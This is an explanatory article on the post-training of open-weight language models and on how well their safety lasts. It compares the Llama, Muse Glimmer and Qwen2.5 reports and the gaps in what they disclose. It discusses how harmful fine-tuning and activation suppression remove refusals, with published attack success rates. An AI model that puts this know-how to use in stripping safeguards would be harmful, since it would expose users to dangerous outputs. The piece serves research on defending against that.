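# Partly disclosed post-training recipes of open-weight models, and why they hide what makes safety durable

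## How open-weight models are trained and how the durability of their safety is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Well-known open-weight language models include Llama from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba, Gemma from Google and many of Mistral's models. Developers train these models in two broad phases. Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of text. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Along with the weights, developers usually publish a report that describes only part of the post-training. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, which can weaken its refusals. The durability of a model's safety is how much of its safety behaviour remains after a stated amount of further training.

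Suppose a bank downloads two chat models of about the same size and fine-tunes both on the same few thousand customer-service dialogues. Before fine-tuning, both models refused requests for help with a burglary. Afterwards, the first still refuses, but the second often complies. The first model's report mentions direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, while the second's mentions only training to imitate example answers. The bank's engineers want to know whether preference optimization caused the difference, because they could then apply it to their own models. To find out, they need to know what each method does to a model, what else went into these two models, and how refusal is measured.

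### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, and pretraining adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model, which continues text but usually does not answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the base version of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model produced George W. Bush's name, followed by fragments about governors, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, answered in two sentences.

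Base models also seldom refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two base models and their post-trained versions. The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of them and the chat version to none. For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4 per cent to 2.1 per cent after post-training. Nearly all the safety behaviour of these two models therefore came from post-training.

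Post-training nearly always begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ an example response with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and $\pi_\theta$ the probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns. SFT minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

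The loss is low when the model gives each token of the example response a high probability, so training makes those tokens more likely. Developers use the same loss in pretraining, but here they leave the prompt tokens out of the sum and take much smaller steps. In safety training, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals. The same loss applies when a user fine-tunes the model later, so if the user's examples pair harmful requests with compliant answers, training makes compliance more likely in the same way it made refusal more likely.

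SFT raises the probability of good answers, but its loss has no term that lowers the probability of bad ones. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model only on the responses that people had preferred in a public dialogue dataset. The probability of the rejected responses rose too, although the model never trained on them. This result comes from one small model, but it shows why developers want methods that also use the rejected responses.

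### Training on preferences

Preference methods start from pairs: for a prompt $x$, a person or another model marks one response, $y_w$, as better than another, $y_l$. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model $r_\phi$, a network that gives a response a single score, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

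Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If the better response scores two points higher, the implied probability that an annotator prefers it is 88 per cent and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so the absolute level of a reward score has no meaning.

The simplest use of a reward model is rejection sampling. The developer lets the current model write $N$ responses to each prompt $x_i$, keeps the one with the highest score,

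$$j_i^{*} = \arg\max_{j \le N}\; r_\phi(x_i, y_{i,j}),$$

and runs SFT on the winners. Lambert puts $N$ at 10 to 30 or more in successful cases, and calls the method "one of the most widely used yet least documented" in preference training. A report that names it leaves a good deal open. Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Taking the best response per prompt yields one training example for every prompt, whereas taking the five best responses overall yields two for the third prompt and none for the fifth. If the neglected prompt happened to be a harmful request, the second variant would contain no refusal of it at all.

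Reinforcement learning goes further and updates the model directly on the scores of its own responses. The usual objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term rewards high scores. The second penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. This penalty is included because the reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

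Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this. It generates a batch of responses with the current weights, $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and estimates for each token an advantage $A_t$: how much better the outcome was than expected at that point. The expectation comes from a second network, the value model. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, PPO maximizes

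$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right].$$

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. It limits these changes because a single batch could otherwise change the model a lot. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it is 20 per cent higher than when the model generated the token, or down once it is 20 per cent lower.

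PPO is expensive, since the developer must run several networks at once. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor freshly generated responses. Their starting point is that the KL-penalized objective has a known best solution,

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big/\,Z(x),$$

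where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $\pi^{*}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Let $h_\theta(y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is positive when the model in training makes a response more likely than the reference does. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss leaves

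$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

At the first step the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has the same loss, $\log 2$. Training then widens the margin between the better and the worse answer, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. If the pairs set a refusal against a harmful answer, DPO pushes the harmful answer down, which SFT never does, so it seems intuitive that DPO would make refusals more durable. However, the loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, and Lambert notes that the probabilities of both often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further.

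Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced, keeps PPO's clipped objective and drops the value model. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R^1,\dots,R^G$, and the advantage of response $i$, in the notation of *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), is

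$$\hat{A}^{i} = \frac{R^{i} - \operatorname{mean}(R^1,\dots,R^G)}{\operatorname{std}(R^1,\dots,R^G)}.$$

GRPO thus scores each response relative to the others for the same prompt. If one answer out of four is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, its advantage is about 1.73 and that of each of the others is about −0.58. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt affects training only through the KL penalty. Developers use GRPO mainly for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and replace the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

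Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), from Hong and colleagues, folds SFT and preference training into one step. Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the model's probability for a response, averaged (geometrically) over its tokens so that long answers are not at a disadvantage, and let the odds be $p/(1-p)$. In the compact form that *RainbowPO* (2024) gives, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\operatorname{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\operatorname{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

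The first term of ORPO's loss is SFT on the better answer. The second rewards the model for giving the better answer higher odds than the worse one. Its weight $\lambda$ is small, at 0.1 to 0.25 in the runs of Hong and colleagues on models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. ORPO has no reference model, so nothing in the loss explicitly ties the model's weights to an earlier version. It also produces no separate SFT model, so researchers cannot measure the effect of the preference term by comparing with one.

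Two other techniques often appear in reports. Distillation trains a model (the student) on the outputs, or the full output probabilities, of another, usually larger model (the teacher), so the student's way of refusing may come from the teacher. Checkpoint averaging averages the weights of several trained versions of one model into a single set. Lambert cites Command A, from the Canadian company Cohere, as a model made by merging specialist models this way.

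### How developers combine the methods

Hardly any released assistant is the product of one method. Write $\theta_0$ for the weights of the base model, $T_k$ for the method of stage $k$ and $D_k$ for its data. Post-training is then a chain,

$$\theta_k = T_k(\theta_{k-1},\, D_k),$$

in which $D_k$ often contains text that the model with weights $\theta_{k-1}$ wrote itself. The weights at the end of a stage are a stage checkpoint. The recipe is the full specification: the stages and their order, the data and their mixture, the settings, and the rule for choosing which checkpoint goes forward. Because each stage inherits both weights and text from the one before, a change in an early stage alters the material on which every later method works.

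Tülu 3 has a comparatively short post-training recipe. According to Lambert, it consists of SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, some with responses from the model being trained, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek trained its 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages. It began with SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples from an earlier experimental model, ran large-scale reinforcement learning, used rejection sampling on the resulting model to build a new SFT set of about 800,000 examples, and finished with reinforcement learning on a mixture of checkable problems and preference rewards. Meta's Llama models went through repeated rounds of several methods. For some newer models, the developer trains specialist models in parallel, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and distils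 them into one. Saying that a model like these "uses DPO" or "uses GRPO" identifies only one step of its training.

How much an outsider can learn about the chain depends on what the developer publishes. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, define open-weight models by the weights alone. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. With a fully open model, the bank's engineers could take the checkpoints from before and after preference training, fine-tune both on the same dialogues, and compare the results. With an open-weight model, they have the final weights, perhaps the base model, and a description of the training in between. Some releases, such as Tülu 3, fall between the two categories. Its post-training is fully open, as Lambert says, but the versions that start from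 Llama 3.1 depend on pretraining data that Meta has not published. Lambert adds that developers have not released full training details for the most complex recent models. Casper and colleagues conclude that a rigorous science of managing the risks of open-weight models will need openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

### Tampering, initial safety and durability

Tampering is any change, malicious or not, to a released model's weights or internal activations that can weaken its safety behaviour. In harmful fine-tuning, some or all of the new training examples are harmful. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, use $p$ for the share of harmful examples and note that a user can include them by accident by not filtering a dataset. In benign fine-tuning, $p = 0$ and the user only wants to improve the model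 at an ordinary task. A user can also tamper with a model without further training, by suppressing the activations that accompany a refusal. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a request.

A model's initial safety, meaning how it behaves as released, is a poor guide to how durable that safety is, and Qi and colleagues offer one explanation. They compared the token probabilities of post-trained models with those of their base models over harmful answers, and found the differences concentrated in the first few tokens. When they made the base Llama-2-7B begin its answers with a short apology and refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent without any training. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on a safety test when post-training has changed little beyond how its answers begin, and brief fine-tuning can reverse that change.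 In one run, brief harmful fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. The evidence comes from two small models of 2023 and early 2024, so how far it holds for later and longer recipes is unknown.

Even when safety scores from before and after fine-tuning are both available, the choice of summary can decide which model looks more durable. Suppose two hypothetical models undergo the same fine-tuning, and the share of safe answers falls from 95 to 80 per cent for model A and from 55 to 50 per cent for model B. A has a much higher final score, but B loses fewer points (5 against 15) and keeps a larger share of its initial score (91 per cent against 84). The ranking changes again if both models started from a base model that answers safely 45 per cent of the time. Post-training then added 50 points to A, of which 35 survive, and 10 points to B, of which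 5 survive, so A is more durable because it keeps 70 per cent of its gain and B keeps 50. A deployer cares mostly about the final score, while someone who wants to know which training method produces lasting safety needs the scores before and after fine-tuning, and preferably the base model's score too.

The amount of tampering matters as much. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A heavy enough test will therefore make all models look alike, and so will a very light one. Huang and colleagues report that fine-tuning a Llama-2 model on a harmless task, classifying film reviews, hardly changed how harmful its answers were, whereas Qi and colleagues cite work in which harmless data did erode safety. These findings need not conflict, since Huang and colleagues say they chose a small learning rate partly because it does not raise harmfulness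 much. A durability figure is nearly impossible to interpret without knowing the data, number of steps and learning rate used in the test.

### The usual measures

The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. For $n$ requests $x_i$ with answers $y_i$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the judge rates } y_i \text{ harmful}\right].$$

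Qi and colleagues use the term "attack success rate" (ASR) only when there is an attack, and otherwise call the same calculation a harmfulness rate. They test 330 requests covering 11 kinds of misuse and use another language model, GPT-4, as the judge. The choice of requests and judge affects the result, so ASRs from different studies are not directly comparable. With 330 requests and a rate near 50 per cent, sampling error gives a 95 per cent margin of about five points either way. The invented model B's drop of 5 points could therefore be noise, unless the study compares the answers request by request.

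Attack success rate (ASR) treats each answer as either harmful or not. The StrongREJECT benchmark scores answers from 0 to 1. A refusal gets 0, and an answer that complies scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. The difference matters after tampering, because a damaged model may agree to a request and then produce something vague or garbled. A lenient judge would count that answer as a successful attack, but its StrongREJECT score would be low.

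Careful studies also check capability, because if fine-tuning has badly damaged a model's general ability, a low harmfulness score is not evidence of durable safety. The model can no longer do much of anything, harmful or not. Huang and colleagues pair their harmful score with fine-tune accuracy, meaning accuracy on the user's own task. In their film-review experiments, this accuracy barely changed as the share of harmful data rose, so a user who looked only at task performance would have noticed nothing wrong. But a model can still classify reviews correctly after losing many other abilities, so a study also needs a broader test before and after the tampering, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across school and professional subjects.

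## The Llama reports: a stacked pipeline and its gaps

The bank's engineers would start with the developer's report to find out how a downloaded model learned to refuse. Meta's reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3 are about the best they could hope for, because they describe post-training stage by stage and give many of the numbers. Both models were trained with several methods that build on one another's output, and both reports leave out details that someone studying durability would most want.

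### Llama 2: five versions of RLHF

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta turned its pretrained models into Llama 2-Chat, a family of assistants released with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta began SFT with public instruction data, but then set aside millions of third-party examples in favour of a much smaller set from paid annotators. It stopped collecting annotations at 27,540 examples and trained for two epochs (passes through the data) with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 64. Meta noticed that the choice of annotation company markedly affected the resulting model, but the main text does not name the companies.

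Meta collected preference data on a far larger scale. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose the better of two answers from different variants of the model. This produced 1,418,091 comparisons, which Meta combined with about 1.5 million from public datasets. Because helpfulness and safety can conflict, Touvron and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each.

Only 18 per cent of the safety comparisons paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. In 47 per cent both answers were safe. In the other 35 per cent both were unsafe, so from those the reward model learned which of two unsafe answers an annotator preferred. Meta left out any comparison in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one.

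Meta used the reward models to train five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until version 4, it used rejection sampling alone. After that, it ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampling model before sampling again. At first, each version trained only on samples from the version just before it. Version 3 was worse than earlier versions at composing rhymes, so Meta began to include the best samples from all earlier versions. A remark about sampling temperature suggests that each new version started again from the base model. If so, earlier versions influenced later ones mainly through their sampled answers, not their weights. Some of version 2's best answers, for example, could still be in the training data of version 5.

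Meta used only the 70B model (70 billion parameters) to generate samples for rejection sampling. It then fine-tuned the smaller models on answers selected from those samples, a form of distillation whose effect Touvron and colleagues left to future work. The refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat therefore came partly from a model ten times as large. Qi and colleagues removed most of these refusals with brief harmful fine-tuning. A 7B model trained on its own samples might have kept its refusals for longer or lost them sooner, and we can't determine which from the released weights.

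In the PPO stage, the reward $R_c$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ combined the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$:

$$R_c(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} R_s(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag or } R_s(y \mid x) < 0.15,\\ R_h(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Meta tagged the prompts that seemed likely to draw out unsafe answers. For all other prompts, the safety score counted only when it fell below 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 per cent of the unsafe answers. An unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could therefore still earn a reward for being helpful. For PPO, Meta set the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the larger ones, so training penalized the small models twice as heavily for moving away from the reference model.

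Meta trained for safety throughout the process, in three steps. Annotators first wrote adversarial prompts with safe answers, and Meta mixed these into SFT. After a few thousand such demonstrations, Meta switched to RLHF with the safety reward model and harder adversarial prompts. It then added context distillation, in which the model answered a risky prompt preceded by an instruction to be safe and responsible. Meta trained the model on that answer with the instruction removed, so that it learned to answer carefully without being told to. The instruction sometimes made good answers vague, so Meta kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

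Touvron and colleagues also tested how much the amount of safety data matters. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six variants, adding between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. More safety data raised the average safety score and removed many of the worst answers, while average helpfulness stayed level. The model also refused more harmless requests, but on ordinary prompts it did so only about 0.05 per cent of the time, even with all the safety data. This was a controlled comparison on one base model, but the scores came from Meta's own reward models. The test shows that the amount of safety data affected initial safety, but its effect on durability is unknown because the variants were not fine-tuned further.

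Another laboratory could copy the stage order and many of the settings from this report, but it could not reproduce the model. Meta released the base and chat weights without the 27,540 examples, its own comparisons, the reward models or the intermediate versions. The main text omits the number of answers sampled per prompt, the number of prompts used for each version and the share of safety examples in each. It summarizes the annotators' guidelines, including the risk categories and attack styles, and an appendix gives more detail on annotation. However, Meta revised the guidelines as it discovered new risks, so early and late batches may have followed different rules. The team compared candidate models first by reward scores, then had human raters check the major versions. The report gives no rule for choosing between a candidate that scored higher on safety and one that scored higher on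 helpfulness.

### Llama 3: six rounds of sampling, SFT and DPO

A year later Meta dropped PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. It instead describes a loop of reward modelling, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO. The report covers the Llama 3.1 models of July 2024, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

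Meta went through the loop six times. In round $r$ it trained a reward model $R_r$ on all the preference data available by then. The best chat model from the previous round wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one. Meta then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the chosen answers, together with synthetic data and a little human-written data, and ran DPO on the result, mainly with the newest preference pairs. Let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained weights, $\text{RS}$ rejection sampling, $H_r$ the rest of the SFT data and $P_r$ the preference pairs. A round is then roughly

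$$\theta_r^{\text{SFT}} = \text{SFT}\big(\theta_0,\; H_r \cup \text{RS}(\theta_{r-1}^{\text{DPO}}, R_r)\big), \qquad \theta_r^{\text{DPO}} = \text{DPO}\big(\theta_r^{\text{SFT}},\, P_r\big).$$

The process was more complicated in practice. Meta sometimes sampled from a model that was best at one skill, such as coding. The answers in the preference pairs came from several models trained with different data and recipes, and annotators could rewrite the answer they preferred to improve it.

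The disclosed learning rate is $10^{-5}$ for both SFT and DPO. SFT ran for 8,500 to 9,000 steps, and DPO used $\beta = 0.1$. The SFT settings are for the largest models, and the method description applies to the 405B model unless otherwise noted. It gives no separate settings for the 8B model, which a small laboratory is much more likely to fine-tune.

Meta also changed the DPO loss in two ways. It left out formatting tokens, such as the markers that end a message, because they appear in both answers and DPO would push their probability up and down at once. It then added the SFT loss on the better answer, with a weight of 0.2:

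$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w).$$

The extra term counteracts DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both answers. Meta cites earlier work for the term but prints no formula, so the report leaves open whether it is a sum or an average over the answer's tokens. This affects how strong the term is. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the better answer by 10 and that of the worse answer by 30. The margin has grown, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. If the extra term is a sum, it rises by 2 and the total loss goes up, so training would avoid this change. If it is an average, it rises by only 0.007 for an answer of 284 tokens, the mean length in Meta's preference data, and the total loss goes down. When the better answer is a refusal, the choice between sum and average helps determine whether DPO can make refusing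 less likely in absolute terms while still widening the margin.

At each stage Meta also averaged the weights of models from experiments with different data or settings, and carried the averaged model forward. A laboratory that followed the published settings exactly would obtain only one of the models in the average, without knowing how many others there were or how they differed.

The report mostly gives shares of the data, where the Llama 2 report gave counts. General English makes up 82 per cent of the preference comparisons. The SFT figures cover only what Meta calls its helpfulness mix, which is 53 per cent general English, 21 per cent reasoning and tool use, and 15 per cent code. Examples with very long texts were 0.11 per cent of that mix, but the report does not give the share of all SFT examples that taught the model to refuse. Meta also adjusted the mix in every round, repeating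 some sources and using less of others, but did not publish the amounts.

One data-cleaning rule may have affected refusals directly. Early models sounded too apologetic, so Meta searched the data for overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" and adjusted how often they occurred. Refusals often open with such words, and Qi and colleagues found that the safety of the small models they studied was concentrated in the first few tokens. A rule about tone could therefore change how refusals begin and perhaps how easily fine-tuning removes them. Meta also wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals and rewrote older safety data to match it. The effect on durability is only a conjecture, but readers told only that the model "uses DPO" would have no reason to test it.

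The safety data contained adversarial prompts, meant to draw out a harmful answer, and borderline prompts, which look similar but deserve a helpful one, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend. Meta used both kinds in SFT and in DPO, and adjusted their proportions to keep down the violation rate (how often the model breaks a safety policy) and the false refusal rate (how often it refuses a harmless request). It found that safety training in DPO worked particularly well when the embeddings of the two answers in a pair (vectors that represent their meaning) were nearly orthogonal, or unrelated.

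According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the 8B models needed a higher share of safety data relative to helpfulness data in the SFT mix to become about as safe as the 70B models. Meta therefore used different safety mixes for different sizes, but the paper does not give the share for any released model. Meta also used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, much as it had trained the smaller Llama 2 models on answers from the largest. If the 8B model lost its refusals faster than the 70B model, the cause could be its size, its safety mix or its greater dependence on a larger model's answers.

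The Llama 3 report has the same gaps that prevent a replication of Llama 2. Meta did not release the data, and the report omits the total numbers of SFT examples and preference comparisons. It mentions a guideline on refusals but does not reproduce it in the main text. The "best performing" checkpoint from each round supplies the samples for the next, but the report does not specify how Meta weighed safety against other abilities when choosing it. Six rounds of SFT and DPO produce eleven stage checkpoints before the final one, and Meta released neither these nor the reward models. It did release Llama Guard 3, a classifier that screens prompts and answers, but this is not the model that scored answers during training. Meta acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the safety scores because the benchmarks are internal.

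### Why "Llama 3 was aligned with DPO" explains so little

The statement is true, since DPO was part of all six rounds. But if the bank's more durable model is Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's account gives the engineers little support for concluding that DPO made its refusals last. Meta describes SFT as highly effective for safety when the balance between adversarial and borderline examples is right, and says that DPO reinforced what the model had learned. Meta chose DPO over PPO because DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests of instruction following, and neither reason concerns how long refusals last.

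To isolate the effect of DPO, the engineers would need the same model trained without it. The closest candidate is the SFT checkpoint from the sixth round, $\theta_6^{\text{SFT}}$. Even if Meta published it, it would not serve as a model without DPO, because it was trained on answers generated by $\theta_5^{\text{DPO}}$. Fine-tuning $\theta_6^{\text{SFT}}$ and $\theta_6^{\text{DPO}}$ on the same customer-service dialogues would measure only what the last round of DPO added. The two might prove equally durable even if earlier rounds of DPO had shaped most of the refusals in the SFT data. If $\theta_6^{\text{DPO}}$ proved more durable, the engineers would still not know whether the cause was the preference loss, the extra SFT term or the safety examples among the newest pairs. Measuring the full effect of DPO would require a second run of all six rounds without it.

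The same statement would be true of a model that had one short pass of DPO on public preference pairs with no harmful requests among them. Even Tülu 3, which shares a base model with Llama 3.1 and also went through preference training, had different data and different stages around that training. If the engineers ran DPO on the bank's other model, they would have to choose the pairs, the number of refusals and the model that writes the answers, and Llama 3's label would not help them choose.

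### Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer

*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a later report, gives details of the tokenizer for Llama 4, Meta's 2025 generation. Meta built this tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, on a mix of 35 per cent code, 35 per cent multilingual text, 15 per cent mathematics and 15 per cent English. These details do not help explain how Llama 4 learned to refuse. The report's account of Muse Glimmer itself is a better comparison with the earlier reports, because it covers post-training and safety.

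Muse Glimmer is a 30B model for agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with tools. It runs on a personal computer. Meta released its weights on 10 August 2026. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) described the release as a partial return to open models after Meta had turned to closed ones. Meta's announcement, as IT-Online reproduced it, covered post-training in one sentence, which mentioned SFT, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning. The report, dated 26 October, also gives the order of these stages and describes the safety training.

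A larger Meta model, Muse Spark, was the teacher at nearly every stage. For the first 95 per cent of pretraining, Muse Glimmer learned to match Muse Spark's next-token probabilities. Meta had recorded these while Muse Spark was still in pretraining, so they probably carried little of its safety training. Later stages could pass on more of it. Meta collected examples from several of Muse Spark's reinforcement learning runs, kept those with a reward above a threshold and favoured later checkpoints. After SFT, Muse Glimmer went through on-policy distillation, in which it wrote its own answers and Muse Spark supplied target probabilities for each token. Reinforcement learning, including RLHF, followed.

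For safety, Meta put refusals and answers to borderline prompts into the SFT data. It also had Muse Spark generate examples of agents performing tasks, and discarded those in which the agent obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in its material, refused a legitimate task or failed to finish. During reinforcement learning, the reward penalized policy violations and favoured helpful answers to legitimate requests. Meta evaluated successive checkpoints on content safety and made corrections during training.

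The main text of *Muse Glimmer 30B* gives no sizes for the post-training datasets, no learning rates and no share of safety data. It says the team reused "established alignment recipes" for safety SFT but doesn't name them. The report describes other parts of the training much more exactly. Meta averaged the last pretraining checkpoint with three earlier ones spaced 600 steps apart, and the report states how many of the 418 groups of weights were stored at each level of precision in one compressed version. The model card hosted by NVIDIA lists the size of the text data, the size of the image data and the collection method as "Undisclosed".

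The table compares what Meta disclosed about post-training in the main texts of the three reports.

| | Llama 2 (2023) | Llama 3 (2024) | Muse Glimmer (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT data | 27,540 examples | Shares of the helpfulness mix | Types of data only |
| Preference data | 1,418,091 comparisons by Meta's annotators | Shares by subject | RLHF mentioned, no amount |
| Mixture by round | Ratios for the reward models, none for each version | Changed every round, no values | No values |
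| Annotator guidelines | Summary, with an appendix on annotation | Brief description | Filtering criteria for agent examples |
| Training settings | SFT and PPO, with the KL coefficient by model size | SFT and DPO for the largest models | About one epoch of SFT, no learning rates |
| Reward models | Design and accuracy, no weights | Design, no weights | Types of reward, no weights |
| Choice of checkpoint | Reward scores, then human raters | "Best performing" | Repeated safety evaluations |
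| Released models | Base and chat | Base and instruct | Final model and a compressed copy |

Each report disclosed fewer of the numbers needed to study durability than the one before. The comparison is a little unfair to Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, because the earlier reports covered Meta's flagships. Its report is also fairly specific about how Meta filtered the safety examples for agents. But the list of released files does not include a separate base model, which Meta had provided for both Llama generations. Without one, outsiders cannot measure how much post-training improved safety, or what fraction of that improvement survives fine-tuning.

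Muse Glimmer's safety also depends partly on how Meta trained its teacher, Muse Spark, which is another unknown. On the day of the release, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised that the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow soon, according to The Indian Express. Researchers could use those weights to compare the teacher's refusals with the student's. However, checkpoints from Muse Spark's reinforcement learning runs generated part of Muse Glimmer's training data, and researchers would still lack those checkpoints.

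## What the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral reports disclose and leave out

If the bank had chosen models from Alibaba, Google or Mistral instead, its engineers would know less about how those models learned to refuse. All three describe the order of post-training stages for at least some of their models, but they give few data quantities and little information about safety training. Like Meta, they train many of their small models on the outputs of larger ones.

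### DPO and GRPO with different data

Alibaba trained Qwen2.5, its late-2024 generation, with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports pretraining on 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for Qwen2. SFT ran for two epochs on more than a million examples, while the learning rate fell from $7 \times 10^{-6}$ to $7 \times 10^{-7}$. That count is uncertain, because the introduction gives one million examples as the total for all three stages.

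The SFT examples covered long answers, mathematics, coding, instruction-following, structured data such as tables, logical reasoning, transfer between languages, and robustness to different system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation). The list does not include refusing harmful requests, but some of the million examples may have been refusals, since the list describes what Alibaba improved over Qwen2 rather than the whole dataset.

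Qwen2.5's DPO stage used about 150,000 preference pairs, all in mathematics, coding, instruction-following and logical reasoning. The SFT model answered new queries in these areas. Answers that passed Alibaba's checks, such as running the code, became the preferred half of a pair, and answers that failed became the rejected half. Meta's DPO data for Llama 3, by contrast, included adversarial prompts and harmless prompts that resembled them. Classing both as "DPO models" would therefore group a model trained on preference pairs about refusal with one whose pairs, as far as Alibaba describes them, mainly taught it to solve problems and follow instructions correctly. If Qwen2.5's refusals proved durable, DPO would be an unlikely cause.

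Alibaba's report first mentions harmlessness when describing the reward model for GRPO. People and automated systems labelled pairs of answers by six criteria: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and freedom from bias. The answers came from Qwen checkpoints at various stages of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and Alibaba added the DPO pairs to the same dataset. The report does not give the number of harmful queries or explain how labellers weighed harmlessness against the other criteria.

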